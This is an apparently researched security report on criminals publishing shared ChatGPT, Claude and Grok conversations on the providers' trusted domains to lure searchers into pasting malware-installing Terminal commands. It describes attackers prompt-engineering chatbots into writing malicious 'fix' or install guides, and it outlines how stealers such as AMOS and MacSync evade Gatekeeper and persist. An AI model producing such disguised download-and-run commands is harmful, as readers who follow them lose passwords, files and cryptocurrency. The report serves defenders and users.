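# Malicious Use of Shared AI Conversations, Artifacts and Custom Assistants on Providers' Trusted Domains

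## What can be published on an AI provider's domain

AI chatbot companies let users publish chats, small web pages and customized chatbots on the company's own website, and since late 2025 criminals have used those pages to spread malware. In December 2025 a Mac user searched Google for a way to clear disk space and landed on conversations at the real chatgpt.com and grok.com. The advice there was to run a command that downloaded a password-stealing program, according to the security company Huntress in *The AI Attack Surface*.

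A provider runs an AI service and owns the domain on which users' published pages appear. The providers covered here are mainly OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Their publishing features differ in detail and change often, but nearly everything a user can publish is a shared conversation, a rendered page or a custom assistant.

### Shared conversations

A shared conversation is a read-only copy of a chat that its author has published at a public link on the provider's domain. The author presses a Share button in the chat to get the link. Anyone with a personal account can do this on ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, and a free account is enough on Claude, according to Anthropic's *Public links for shared chats*. On ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, anyone with the link can read the chat without an account.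 xAI (2025) describes the same arrangement for Grok, with a page where authors can revoke their links.

Sharing is more restricted on business accounts. Only members of a ChatGPT workspace can open links shared from it, and members of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans cannot create public links. Google (2026) disables public Gemini links for work accounts until an administrator turns them on.

The page is a snapshot. Messages the author adds later do not appear unless the author updates the page, which ChatGPT and Claude allow but Gemini does not. Google deletes Gemini links after six months by default. Readers on ChatGPT and Gemini can continue the conversation in a private copy, while Claude's shared chats are view-only.

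### Rendered pages

A rendered page is a working web page that a user creates in a chatbot and then publishes. The user describes what the page should do, the chatbot writes the code, and the service runs it. The page doesn't have to look like a chat, and can be a game, a chart, a sales dashboard or an imitation of a download page.

Pages published from Claude are called artifacts. According to Anthropic's *Share artifacts*, paying users can open an artifact to anyone with the link, but on Team and Enterprise plans an owner has to allow it. Free users can publish an older type made in a chat. Most shared artifacts can be viewed without an account. An author can update an artifact made in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, by publishing again to the same address, and Anthropic notes that anyone with the page open sees the update in place.

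ChatGPT has had two features of this kind. The older one is canvas, a side panel for writing and code. OpenAI's *What is the canvas feature in ChatGPT* described sharing, including of running web pages, as available on every plan. The Decoder reported that in 2026 OpenAI removed canvas from its GPT-5.5 models but kept it for paying users of older models for a transition period. The newer feature is ChatGPT Sites, for Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise accounts. According to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, anyone can open a public Site without signing in, and deploying a change updates the live version. The same document forbids Sites that distribute malware, enable phishing or impersonate people or organizations.

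Gemini's version is also called Canvas, and users can share its apps by public link. Google's *Canvas safety and security in Gemini Apps* tells people who receive a link to consider who made the app, and notes that even a friend who shares the link may not have made the app. Grok's version is Grok Build. According to xAI's *Grok Build on web and mobile* (2026), it has been available on every plan since August 2026, and the creator decides whether an app is private, open to anyone with the link or open to the whole internet.

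Because a page can change, one that is harmless when inspected can later carry a harmful link at the same address. Authors have less ability to make such changes to a shared conversation, and on Gemini they have none.

### Custom assistants

A custom assistant is a chatbot that a user has configured with a name, an icon and instructions and published on the provider's site. OpenAI's custom GPTs are the best known. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT consists of instructions that set its behavior, example prompts, uploaded files and, in some cases, connections to outside services. Visitors may be able to see a GPT's public page without signing in, but they must sign in to chat. The builder can edit a GPT after publishing it, and the changes go live when the builder selects Update.

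OpenAI is phasing out custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish new ones, according to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, though existing ones still work. OpenAI plans to retire them in most Enterprise workspaces on December 11, 2026, and wants builders to move to plugins, which bundle instructions, files and connected apps.

Google's counterpart is the Gem. Google's *Share a Gem from Gemini Apps* describes a "Public" setting under which anyone can find a Gem through Google and use it without signing in, and anyone with editing rights can rewrite its instructions later. Google's *Create & manage AI mini-apps or custom workflows as Gems* describes the same setting for small multi-step apps. Google may have already shut down Gems. In September 2026, Android Authority's *Worried about losing Gemini Gems?* found code in Google's app that pointed to a shutdown on November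 17, but that date was only planned, and Google had already moved it once.

On Grok, by contrast, users publish a template, and whoever installs it gets an independent copy in their own account, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Template Marketplace* (2026). This is thin evidence, because Basenor is a shop for Tesla accessories with a news page.

### Where the pages live

The table covers the features that matter most here. An ellipsis stands for the identifier of the individual page.

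| Published page | Who can publish it | Who can open it | Address |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT shared conversation | Personal accounts | Anyone with the link | `chatgpt.com/share/…` |
| Claude shared chat | Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans | Anyone with the link | `claude.ai/share/…` |
| Gemini shared chat | Personal accounts; work accounts if an administrator agrees | Anyone with the link | `g.co/gemini/share/…` |
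| Grok shared conversation | Grok users | Anyone with the link | on `grok.com` |
| ChatGPT Site | Plus, Pro, Business; Enterprise if an administrator agrees | Anyone, if the Site is public | on `chatgpt.site` |
| Claude artifact | All plans, with limits on Free, Team and Enterprise | Anyone with the link, for most artifacts | on `claude.ai`; from Claude Code, `claude.ai/code/artifact/…` |
| Gemini Canvas app | Gemini users | Anyone with the link | a public link from Gemini |
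| Grok Build app | All plans | Whoever the creator allows | `appname.grok.me` |
| Custom GPT | No new ones from personal accounts | Anyone may see the page; chatting needs an account | `chatgpt.com/g/…` |
| Gem | Gemini users, until the reported shutdown | Anyone, if the Gem is public | `gemini.google.com/gem/…` |

The path for custom GPTs appears in a user's complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Need Publishing Access for GPT Assistant (App Store Blocked)*.

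*Google now lets you share Gemini Gems* (9to5Google, 2025) includes an example of a shared Gem's address, `gemini.google.com/gem/abcxyz123?usp=sharing`. Everything before the first single slash is the host name, which is read from right to left. Its last two parts, `google.com`, are the domain, which Google has registered and nobody else can use. `gemini` is a subdomain, a label that the owner of a domain can put in front of it at will. Anyone can register a domain and add a familiar name as a subdomain, so `google.com.example.net` would belong to the owner of `example.net`, not to Google.

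The path, `/gem/abcxyz123`, comes after the slash and identifies one page on the site. The query starts at the question mark and passes extra details to the server. In most of the addresses in the table, only the path separates a user's page from the company's own, so `chatgpt.com/share/…` and OpenAI's home page have the same domain. Grok Build gives every app its own subdomain, a name in front of `grok.me`. ChatGPT Sites use a separate domain, `chatgpt.site`, which differs from the main one only in its ending, so a reader would have to know that it is for users' pages to recognize one from the address.

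The padlock or "secure" notice in a browser depends on a site certificate, a small file that ties a host name to a cryptographic key. A certificate authority, an organization whose signature browsers accept, issues the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. When a browser connects, it checks the certificate's signature, dates and host name, and the server proves that it holds the matching key. If these checks succeed, the browser has reached a server that acts for the owner of that host name, and outsiders cannot read or alter the traffic on the way.

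The certificate covers the host name, not the path, so it doesn't verify who wrote the text on a given page or whether the text is true. In one case Huntress investigated, a victim searching for Claude on a Mac reached a shared Claude conversation made to look like an Apple Support guide. The conversation was on Anthropic's own server, so, as Huntress noted, the victim saw neither a misspelled domain nor a certificate warning.

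### ClickFix, infostealers and malvertising

The fake Apple guide used ClickFix, a trick in which a page persuades the reader to paste and run a command that installs malware. The page describes a problem, such as a full disk or a program that needs installing, and offers a command as the fix. The reader pastes it into Terminal (the Mac program for typed commands) or PowerShell (a Windows equivalent). When run, the command downloads the malware from a server the attacker controls and starts it. Because the reader runs the command, the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the browser or operating system. Chat transcripts suit this trick because people ask chatbots for commands and normally paste in the answers.

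The malware is usually an infostealer, a program that copies passwords, browser cookies, keys and cryptocurrency wallets and sends them to the attacker. In the fake Apple guide case, Huntress found a stealer called MacSync, which took browser cookies, the contents of the Mac's password store, Telegram sessions and the keys that give access to servers and cloud accounts. The December searcher got a different stealer, AMOS. A browser stores a cookie after each sign-in so that the user doesn't have to sign in again, and an attacker who copies it can often enter the account without the password or the second code. On a work computer, the damage can therefore reach the employer's systems within hours.

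Malvertising is the use of paid advertisements, here mostly search ads, to send people to malicious pages. The attacker pays to appear above the ordinary results when somebody searches for, say, a chatbot's desktop app. The victim of the fake Apple guide arrived through a sponsored Google result. Malvertising brings people to the page, ClickFix instructions on the page trick them into running a command, and the infostealer it installs takes data the attacker can profit from. Criminals used all three long before they began putting the page on AI providers' domains.

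### Whose page it is

A malicious shared page sits on the AI provider's own domain, but a criminal created it by opening an account and pressing the Share button, as the provider meant users to do. In ordinary phishing, the criminal registers a look-alike domain and controls both the address and the page. In a website break-in, the criminal gets past a company's defenses and alters pages the company wrote. Sharing a page requires no break-in, so there is no vulnerability to patch. Any remedy has to come from what the provider permits, labels or removes, or from what readers and their employers block.

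The chatbot writes much of the text in a shared conversation, but the person who shares it chooses the questions and which answer to publish. Huntress describes attackers who steered a conversation toward a malicious "fix" and then shared it. OpenAI lets a user share a single response without the rest of the chat, and Google lets a user share one prompt with its response. A reader may therefore see what looks like ChatGPT's or Gemini's own advice without the earlier messages that steered the chatbot to it.

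Readers usually can't find out who created a shared page. OpenAI makes shared conversation links anonymous by default. Google leaves the author's name and account off shared chats. On a public Claude Code artifact, visitors from outside the author's organization see the notice "Content is user-generated and unverified" where colleagues would see the author's name. This anonymity is reasonable, since most people who share a chat are not criminals and may not want their names on it, but it leaves the domain as the only fact about the page's origin that a reader can check.

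OpenAI advises people who receive a link to first check that the address is on chatgpt.com and that they trust the sender. Every malicious conversation on chatgpt.com passes the domain check. Checking the sender would help, but a person who arrives from a search result has no sender to evaluate.

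## Why software and people trust the address

Inherited trust is the confidence a user's page gets from its domain, and it arises in two ways. Security software looks up the address in a list or database and acts on the entry it finds. A person sees a name they know and stops worrying. Either can happen without the other, so fixing one may not fix the other.

Software's trust in an address starts with domain reputation, a score or category that a security tool assigns to a whole domain. Judging the whole domain is sensible as long as one owner publishes everything on it, because its past is then a good guide to its next page. This practice also gives criminals a reason to get onto domains with a clean past. *Hostnames coming to Spamhaus Domain Blocklist (DBL) for increased accuracy* (Miller, 2021), written for the blocklist publisher Spamhaus, calls a reputable domain "a precious commodity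 to a bad actor" because it can help them avoid immediate detection.

### What each filter can read

A tool can judge only the part of an address that it can read. Because the made-up address `https://chatgpt.com/share/abc` begins with "https", the browser encrypts its request, including the path `/share/abc`, before sending it. The browser normally sends the host name, `chatgpt.com`, unencrypted in its first message, so a device on the network between browser and server can read the site's name but not the path.

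An office's web gateway or proxy, which filters staff traffic to the internet, is in this position. According to the firewall maker Fortinet, a firewall that inspects only certificates cannot block one page on a site and allow another. To do that, it has to decrypt the traffic, which Fortinet calls deep inspection.

Many gateways also sort sites by category. Palo Alto Networks, another firewall maker, assigns each site up to four categories, based mainly on its content, and runs new and unknown sites through machine-learning models in real time. ChatGPT's site is already known, so a newly published conversation there may well pass under the site's existing category, although a gateway that decrypts traffic could in principle treat the page separately.

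Company computers have the same split. *Understanding SmartScreen and Network Protection* (text/plain, 2025), by an engineer who works on Microsoft's Defender security product, describes two mechanisms. Microsoft's Edge browser sends the full address to SmartScreen, Microsoft's reputation service. For Chrome, Firefox and other programs on Windows, a Defender component called Network Protection monitors connections from outside those programs, checking the host name and the server's numeric address.

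Administrators can add their own entries, but according to Microsoft's *Indicator of compromise (IoC) overview*, a rule against a single HTTPS path works only in Edge. In an office where everybody uses Chrome, an administrator therefore can't use this tool to block one malicious shared conversation without blocking all of chatgpt.com.

Mail filters can check more of the address, because the message contains the whole link. Abusix, which supplies blocklists to mail operators, normally lists the entire registered domain so that spammers can't escape by switching subdomains. Where a service gives out free subdomains, Abusix lists only the abused one. For link shorteners and online storage, it lists individual links, because it regards some large services as "too big to block". A listing expires about 5.2 days after the link last appeared in spam.

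Abusix created these single-link lists after finding that spammers used services like Google Drive and Yandex Disk to get around its domain list. Spamhaus also keeps one list for domains and hosts and another that includes individual URLs.

The same method would suit shared conversations, but Abusix builds its lists from messages that reach its spam traps, which are domains that should receive no genuine mail. Many of these lures don't travel by mail, so a mail filter has no message to check. *LLMShare* (Maharaj, 2026) reports that victims reached ClickFix pages through search results rather than email in four of five cases. That figure comes from customers of Push Security, the browser-security company where Maharaj works, so it may not hold elsewhere.

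Ad review comes earlier on that route, and it did not stop these pages. *Threat Actors Abuse claude.ai Shared Chat for ClickFix Malvertising Campaign*, a report by the security company Trend Micro, describes Google ads that linked directly to share addresses on claude.ai. A reviewer who only compared the advertised domain with the landing page's domain would have found no mismatch.

### Listing a single page

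Google Safe Browsing is the blocklist behind the full-page warnings in Chrome and several other browsers, and its design does allow for a bad page on a good domain. According to Google's *URLs and Hashing*, the browser breaks each address into combinations of host and path, up to 30 of them, and checks them all. Suppose a victim clicks an ad and lands on the made-up address `chatgpt.com/share/abc?gad_source=1`, where the part after the question mark is a tag from Google's ad system. The browser checks four strings:

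- `chatgpt.com/share/abc?gad_source=1`
- `chatgpt.com/share/abc`
- `chatgpt.com/share/`
- `chatgpt.com/`

Google can therefore list one conversation, every shared conversation on ChatGPT, or the whole site. One of the strings leaves out the ad tag, so a listing for the conversation works whichever ad brought the reader there. The browser computes a hash (a fixed-length fingerprint) of each string and, when it needs an answer from Google's server, sends only the first four bytes of the hash.

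A threat list can include a page only after somebody has found it, so a conversation that a criminal published an hour ago is probably on no list. Google concedes that the lists browsers download periodically have become less effective as threats have multiplied and sped up. In response, it offers a real-time mode, in which the browser asks the server about addresses it does not recognize.

Before the real-time check, the browser compares the address with a "Global Cache" of sites that Google considers likely to be benign. According to Google's *Real Time Mode*, if any one of the address's combinations matches, the browser skips the live check and uses only the downloaded list. One of the combinations for every ChatGPT shared conversation is `chatgpt.com/`. If that entry is in the cache, every page that a stranger publishes on the domain gets the older, slower check. Google does not say there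 which sites the cache contains. ChatGPT seems an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

Even quick blocklisting may come too late. Between May 6 and May 14, 2026, Trend Micro counted 289 traffic hits on at least 45 different shared chats on claude.ai, or roughly six per chat. The busiest chat had 55. The real totals are probably higher, since Trend Micro counted only hits in its own monitoring. Still, a campaign that spreads its visitors over dozens of addresses loses little when one is blocklisted, and the attacker can replace it by sharing another chat.

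Blocking the whole domain would solve the timing problem, and Google does this to smaller sites. Immich, an open-source photo application, ran test copies of its software on subdomains of immich.cloud. Google's Safe Browsing flagged them as deceptive, and the developers realized that "a single flagged subdomain would apparently invalidate the entire domain". According to It's FOSS's *Safe Browsing Flags Open Source Photo App Immich Web URLs as Dangerous*, an appeal worked only briefly before Google flagged the whole domain again, and the team decided to move its test pages to a separate domain.

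A project of that size can withstand such a mistake. The same warning on chatgpt.com would cut people off from a service they use for work every day, to protect them from a tiny fraction of its pages.

### Does every signal disappear?

Trend Micro and Maharaj both overstate how completely automated defenses fail when attackers use a trusted domain, and their own reports contain evidence against the claim. Trend Micro wrote that when the campaign moved to claude.ai, "every traditional defensive signal collapses", leaving defenders with no automated controls and only the vigilance of users. Maharaj similarly claims that domain reputation, URL categories and Safe Browsing all treat chatgpt.com and claude.ai as trusted. Both are right about the domain itself, which is neither misspelled nor newly registered.

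Push's software detected the pages automatically at several customers, and even one such detection shows that users are not the only remaining defense. The software runs in the browser, where it can examine how a person arrived at a page and what the page does after it loads. The only evidence of how well this works is Push's description of its own product, which gives no figure for pages it missed.

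The attack also has to leave the provider's domain at some point, and the attacker's own server lacks the provider's reputation. In the case Maharaj describes, the downloaded program was already flagged on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus scanners. But attackers replace their servers often and show scanners a harmless page, so these warning signs are less reliable than they seem.

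Gatekeeper, the macOS feature that checks downloaded applications, does not inspect commands that a user pastes into Terminal, according to Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust*, and the pasted command looks much like ordinary system administration. The activity that follows is less ordinary, and Huntress advises defenders to watch for scripts that ask for the user's password and for hidden programs in the user's home folder. Trend Micro recommends software that looks for the malware on each computer and monitoring for unexpected commands after web browsing, so defenders do seem to have some automated controls to fall back on.

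So the attack gets past the cheapest and earliest check, which blocks pages by domain. The remaining checks need software in the browser or on the computer, or a gateway that decrypts traffic. Companies can buy these, but many people at home have none, and for them Trend Micro's bleak description is nearly accurate.

### How well people read addresses

Security experts commonly tell people to check that an address leads to the site they expect. *What is this URL's Destination?* (Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters, 2020) tested whether people can do this by asking 1,929 participants from two crowd-work platforms where each of 23 addresses would lead. Of these participants, 92.7% were right about both of the plainest addresses, `microsoft.com` and `google.com`.

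The researchers then put an organization's name either in the domain, as in `profile.facebook.com`, or in the subdomain, as in `facebook.profile.com`, which belongs to whoever owns profile.com. Each participant saw six of each kind and, on average, got 5.2 right when the name was in the domain and 1.2 when it was in the subdomain. Only 8.3% reliably picked the domain. About a third always chose the organization whose name they saw, wherever it appeared.

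Experience helped only a little. The heaviest technology users judged 25.4% of the subdomain addresses correctly, compared with 15.9% for the group with the least coding experience. The researchers considered their sample a best case, since people who take online surveys for money tend to know the web better than most.

People do no better with the page in front of them. Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, showed 1,180 people in the United States a screenshot of Google's sign-in page at the address `accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com`, which belongs to a link shortener. When asked to identify the website, 85% said Google and 13% went by the address. The team, all at Google, tried seven address bar designs, most of which drew attention to the real domain, but none significantly changed how comfortable people felt about logging in. Those who felt comfortable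 mostly said the page looked familiar or that they trusted Google.

The same team also ran a field experiment on the legal company name that Chrome then showed beside the address of sites whose owners had passed extra checks. Chrome hid the name from 1% of users of its standard version, and most of the behavior the team measured stayed the same.

Smaller studies suggest that people care about addresses, even if they seldom check them properly. In *Eyes on the Phish(er)* (2024), participants rarely hovered over a link to see where it led, but the two who did so in a phishing email both reported the email. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024), 16 participants (64%) mentioned the address when explaining why a text message seemed convincing or suspicious. One trusted a link because it ended in .edu, which seemed harder to fake.

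*I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible* (Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea, 2021) reports that 153 people judged addresses with 65% accuracy when the domain was highlighted and 93% accuracy when they had a full written report on the address.

The false addresses in these experiments fooled people who misread them. A shared conversation is harder to guard against because its address is genuine. Even someone who correctly works out that the registered domain is chatgpt.com and that OpenAI owns it will find nothing wrong, so the address-reading skills that most anti-phishing training tries to teach don't help. Neither Albakry and colleagues nor Thompson and colleagues tested a stranger's page on a genuine domain, so their figures don't show how much more effective a genuine domain makes a lure.

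### Following a chatbot's bad advice

A victim trusts the page partly for its address and partly because it looks like advice from a chatbot. There is some evidence on how people treat such advice when it is bad. In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) recruited 15 Windows users who were not security professionals and told them they were trying out a new security chatbot. Each participant had to set up a password, antivirus software, a firewall, disk encryption and a screen lock on a work laptop.

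The chatbot gave sound advice for the first three tasks. For the last two, without telling anyone, the researchers switched to a version they had trained to give harmful advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters. Eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it.

Many participants doubted the bad chatbot, but some followed its instructions anyway. Across the tasks that used it, the researchers classed participants as distrusting it 17 times and trusting it 11 times. One participant, who had never configured a firewall, had little confidence in the instructions but carried them out. Another complained that the chatbot gave no good reason for its password advice, then made a password from the names of an acquaintance and a pet.

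Familiarity with the task protected people somewhat. Most rejected the suggestion to switch off the screen lock, a feature they knew. More people accepted the advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because it fit what they already believed.

This was a small laboratory study, and its conditions encouraged participants to comply. They had no internet access to check the chatbot's advice, and in the scenario they were given, an employer supplied the chatbot. They also chatted with it themselves, whereas the reader of a shared conversation reads someone else's exchange. The result about familiarity probably carries over best to shared conversations. A person who has to search for how to free up disk space is unlikely to know what a Terminal command does, which makes it harder for them to notice that the advice is wrong.

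### Huntress's five layers of trust

Huntress attributes the success of the December 2025 disk-space lure to five layers of trust. People trust the search engine to put good results at the top. They trust the platform, here chatgpt.com and grok.com. They trust the format because the page looks like any other chat, with numbered steps and formatted code blocks. They trust the content because Terminal really is a tool for maintaining a Mac. They also trust the act of copying commands, having done it many times from Stack Overflow, Reddit or Apple's forums.

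This explanation is an interpretation. Huntress investigated an infection and reproduced the search results, but it reports no interviews with victims and no comparison with one of the layers missing. Other evidence supports some of the layers. The people who felt comfortable on the fake Google page because it looked familiar were relying on something like format, and the participants who accepted the antivirus advice were relying on content. It is unknown how much each layer contributes, and the five are hard to separate because, for example, a conversation on chatgpt.com has both the platform and the format.

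Trend Micro's data are the closest thing to a comparison between a provider's domain and look-alike ones. Before the campaign moved to claude.ai, it used look-alike names on GitLab Pages, a free web-hosting service. Trend Micro recorded 753 hits there in the first six days, and 337 hits in the last 25 days, when all the lures it observed were on claude.ai. One might expect more hits on claude.ai if the provider's domain drew people in, but hits depend heavily on how many ads the attackers bought, and they don't measure infections. The trusted domain may make visitors more likely to paste the command, though Trend Micro has no figure for that.

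### What the domain check answers

Checking a page's domain shows who hosts it, which helps people spot a fake bank site. Thompson and colleagues reason that an organization that controls a registered domain can typically control every subdomain and path within it. OpenAI has this control over chatgpt.com in the sense that it can delete any shared conversation. But readers also need to know who made the page and why, and the domain doesn't show that because users create the conversations. Huntress similarly writes that platform trust "does not automatically transfer to user-generated content".

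People seem to distinguish a platform's own statements from what its users post well enough elsewhere. Few would take a random YouTube video for a statement by Google. The distinction is harder to make with a shared AI conversation, because both the wording and the page design come largely from the provider's own product.

On ChatGPT and Claude, the one clue in the address is `/share/` in the path, which marks a conversation that a user published. But a reader has to know what the word means there, and also has to notice it. Albakry and colleagues note that several browsers, including Chrome and Safari, had started to gray out or hide everything except the domain. Browser makers did this to help people spot look-alike sites, but it also makes `/share/` easier to miss.

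## Shared conversations that carry malicious instructions

The attackers behind the December 2025 disk-space pages needed no special tools. According to Huntress, they steered a chat toward a malicious "fix", shared the chat, and then tried to get the link seen by people searching for help.

An attacker can also clean up a conversation before sharing it, so that the reader sees a sensible question and a confident answer. Another malicious chat, which came to light the same month, posed as an installation guide. According to Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat*, its makers used prompt engineering (carefully worded requests) to get the exact guide they wanted from ChatGPT, then cleaned up the dialogue that had led to it. Malwarebytes' *Google ads funnel Mac users to poisoned AI chats* (2025) notes that anyone sharing a chat can curate a short, clean conversation and leave out how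 it came about.

### How the text got into the chat

It is well established that these pages were on the providers' real domains and that the commands on them installed malware. Several security companies opened the pages and published screenshots. Attackers published at least some of the pages from ordinary user accounts, since Anthropic banned the accounts responsible for one Claude campaign after Trend Micro reported it.

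It is much less certain how the malicious text got into the chatbot's half of the conversation. Kaspersky states as fact that the attackers used prompt engineering, and a press release from Kaspersky (2025) repeats this, but neither shows the prompts or the messages the attackers removed. Malwarebytes gives a similar account, but it relied on other companies' research, so this is not independent confirmation.

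Jonathan Semon, an analyst who co-wrote Huntress's report on the December case, suggested another plausible tactic, according to IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help*. Attackers could have a chatbot load a file from another server and display the file's text, which would look like the chatbot's own answer. OpenAI did not respond to IT Brew's questions, and xAI replied, "Legacy Media Lies."

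If ChatGPT wrote the guide, OpenAI could train it to refuse to write commands that download and run code from a disguised address. If ChatGPT only displayed someone else's text, refusals would help much less, and OpenAI would have to check conversations when users share them. The providers could probably tell from their own logs which happened, but none of these reports includes such evidence from a provider.

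### The infection of December 5, 2025

On December 5, 2025, Huntress investigated an alert for Atomic macOS Stealer (AMOS) on a customer's Mac. The user had searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS". The analysts did not find the phishing email or doctored installer they had expected.

Two links appeared near the top of the results, one to a ChatGPT conversation about deleting system data and one to a Grok conversation that promised to "clear space safely". The analysts got similar results with other phrasings, such as "free up storage on Mac". The links were very likely advertisements. The analysts' report calls them "highly ranked", which suggests ordinary search results, but Semon told IT Brew that the customer had clicked a sponsored link. *How online search and AI can install malware*, an article on the Mac website The Eclectic Light Company, describes repeating the search and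 also finding the ChatGPT link among the sponsored results. Google told IT Brew that it had suspended the ad accounts linked to the campaigns.

The user chose the ChatGPT link. The page had numbered steps, a command in a code block, and assurances that the procedure "does not touch your personal data". The Grok page gave the same instructions with a slightly different disguised address.

The command contained the address of the attacker's server, disguised in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits that a computer can decode instantly but a person can't read. The command downloaded a script (a file of further commands) from that address and ran it. The Eclectic Light Company points out that `curl`, the name of a standard download tool, was still readable in the command. This was a clue, because a command that is supposed to delete files has little reason to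 download one.

The script then displayed "System Password:" in Terminal. According to The Eclectic Light Company, the genuine prompt is "Password:" followed by a small key symbol, and nothing appears as the user types. The fake prompt showed the password in plain text. A regular Terminal user might notice the difference, but someone who had to look up how to free disk space probably wouldn't.

After the user typed their password, the script checked it against the Mac's account records without opening a window or offering Touch ID. It saved the correct password, unencrypted, in a hidden file, then used it to run commands as root, the account with full control of the machine. The user believed they had entered their password once for a maintenance job.

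Next came a check for a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind researchers use to study malware. After that the script installed the stealer itself in the user's home folder, under a name beginning with a dot, which hides a file from the Mac's normal folder view. The AMOS program looks for:

- passwords, cookies and autofill data saved in browsers
- application passwords, Wi-Fi credentials and certificates in the Keychain, the Mac's password store
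- files belonging to cryptocurrency wallets.

It packs what it finds into one archive and sends that to the attacker.

The script also looked for Ledger Wallet and Trezor Suite, two apps for hardware wallets (small devices that hold the keys to their owner's cryptocurrency). It replaced either app, if found, with a fake that told the owner to re-enter their seed phrase, supposedly for security reasons. A seed phrase is the list of words that restores a wallet, so anyone who has it can take the money.

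Finally, the malware added a LaunchDaemon, an instruction that macOS carries out at every startup, to run a hidden script. Every second, the script checked which user was logged in and relaunched the stealer if somebody had stopped it, so neither restarting the Mac nor quitting the program would get rid of it. Semon told IT Brew that the danger for employers is that a leaked password or a backdoor on one administrator's machine is enough to let ransomware in.

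In December, Huntress wrote that the incident was not ClickFix, a term it associated with fake "prove you're human" prompts. By 2026 it was calling the same instructions "ClickFix-like". Kaspersky uses the term more broadly, and its usage also covers the disk-space conversation.

### Why macOS never checked the download

Gatekeeper's check of a downloaded app depends on a label called the quarantine attribute, which the browser attaches to the file. When the user first opens the app, macOS detects the label, and Gatekeeper checks, among other things, whether an identified developer signed the app. If the check fails, macOS warns the user or blocks the app from opening.

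In the Huntress case, the user's own command downloaded the malware with `curl`, which, unlike a browser, doesn't attach the label. The command first fetched a script that ran inside Terminal, where Gatekeeper doesn't check. The program that followed also came through `curl`, so it had no label to prompt macOS to check it.

The attackers' script included a step to remove the quarantine label from the program, which Huntress found odd because the program had no such label. The program had only an ad hoc signature, which does not identify a developer, so Gatekeeper would probably have stopped it if it had arrived as an ordinary browser download.

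Apple can't simply block Terminal and `curl`, because developers and administrators use them for legitimate work every day. The Eclectic Light Company argues that macOS could do little to stop the attack because the attackers had tricked the user into bypassing its protections at each step.

### The fake ChatGPT Atlas guide

The case Kaspersky described used a different pretext, a download of OpenAI's web browser, Atlas. People who searched Google for "chatgpt atlas" could see a sponsored link to chatgpt.com at the top of the page, with a title offering Atlas for Mac. The link opened a shared conversation containing a brief installation guide, which told readers to paste one line into Terminal and grant every permission requested.

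The chatgpt.com domain probably helped this lure more than the disk-space one. People looking for OpenAI's browser have reason to expect it on a site OpenAI owns, while people trying to clean up a Mac have no particular reason to expect the answer there.

A line above the chat read "This is a copy of a conversation between ChatGPT & anonymous". Kaspersky thinks a careful user would immediately realize that this was a stranger's chat, while a less careful one might take the guide at face value. The line was accurate, but it named ChatGPT first, and readers had to work out for themselves that the anonymous user had decided what the guide would contain.

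The rest resembled the Huntress infection. The script kept asking for the Mac's password until it got the right one, then installed AMOS. Kaspersky found that, besides passwords and wallets, the program took text, PDF and Word files from the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders. It also installed a backdoor that started with the computer and let the attackers control it remotely.

Kaspersky then asked ChatGPT whether it should follow the instructions, and ChatGPT answered that following them was not safe. This was only one test, but in it ChatGPT advised against instructions that the attackers had presented under its name. The result also suggests that readers who doubt a command can check it by pasting it into a new chat and asking what it does before running it in Terminal.

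A shared conversation can link to the malicious command instead of containing it. The Hacker News (2026) reported on another campaign from December 2025, which the security company Sophos had tracked. Sponsored links for searches such as "how to clean up your Mac" led to shared ChatGPT conversations, which sent readers to a page that imitated GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. A provider that scanned its shared chats only for dangerous commands could miss such a conversation.

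### "Shared by Apple Support"

Moonlock's *Hackers are using shared Claude chats to drop malware* (2026) reports that on May 10, 2026, Berk Albayrak, a security engineer at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, described a similar lure on Claude. The conversation was disguised as a guide to installing Claude Code on a Mac, as TechRepublic's *Mac Users Warned Over Fake Claude Install Instructions* also reported, and was presented as coming from Apple Support. Trend Micro's traffic records show visits to malicious Claude chats from May 6. Some of the chats it saw used the name "Corda Team" instead of Apple Support.

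The label "Shared by Apple Support" appeared in the top right corner of the page, where Claude shows who shared a chat. Zscaler's *ClaudeFix* concludes that the attackers "likely" set their display name on Claude to "Apple Support", after which Claude added the label automatically. Huntress' *How a Google Search for Claude Led to MacSync* states this as fact. The explanation is simple and fits the screenshots, but neither company cites confirmation from Anthropic.

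The line about authorship gave attentive readers a reason for doubt on ChatGPT, but on Claude the attacker could write part of it, so a reader who checked who had shared the page would have found a reassuring answer. Apple has no obvious reason to publish installation guides for Anthropic's software, but Huntress thinks the label made it look as if the two companies were sharing the instructions jointly.

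Zscaler's customers visited these chats between June 12 and June 19, 2026, after clicking Google ads for searches such as "claude code". The chats were gone by the time Zscaler published its findings. The malware was MacSync, which tried to gain access differently from AMOS. It first tried to open a folder that macOS protects. If that failed, it showed a window titled "Full Disk Access required!" and opened the Mac's real settings page, where the user could grant the permission. Until the user did so, the malware downloaded itself again each time they opened Terminal.

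The Huntress customer who followed the fake Apple guide in July became suspicious and shut the Mac down. This destroyed some of the evidence, so the analysts obtained a sample from the attackers' server instead. They reconstructed an infection in six stages, which went well beyond copying passwords:

- The theft script came fresh from the server and ran only in memory, so the attackers could change it for each victim and left little on the disk for antivirus software to find.
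- A remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider operate the computer, started at every login.
- A separate helper program asked for permission to record the screen.
- Altered wallet apps waited for the owner to open them and then asked for the recovery phrase.

Josh Kiriakoff, one of the analysts, pointed out that the theft of a recovery phrase does the most lasting damage. A victim can change a password, and a stolen session eventually expires, but nobody can reset a recovery phrase.

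### The fake Codex guides

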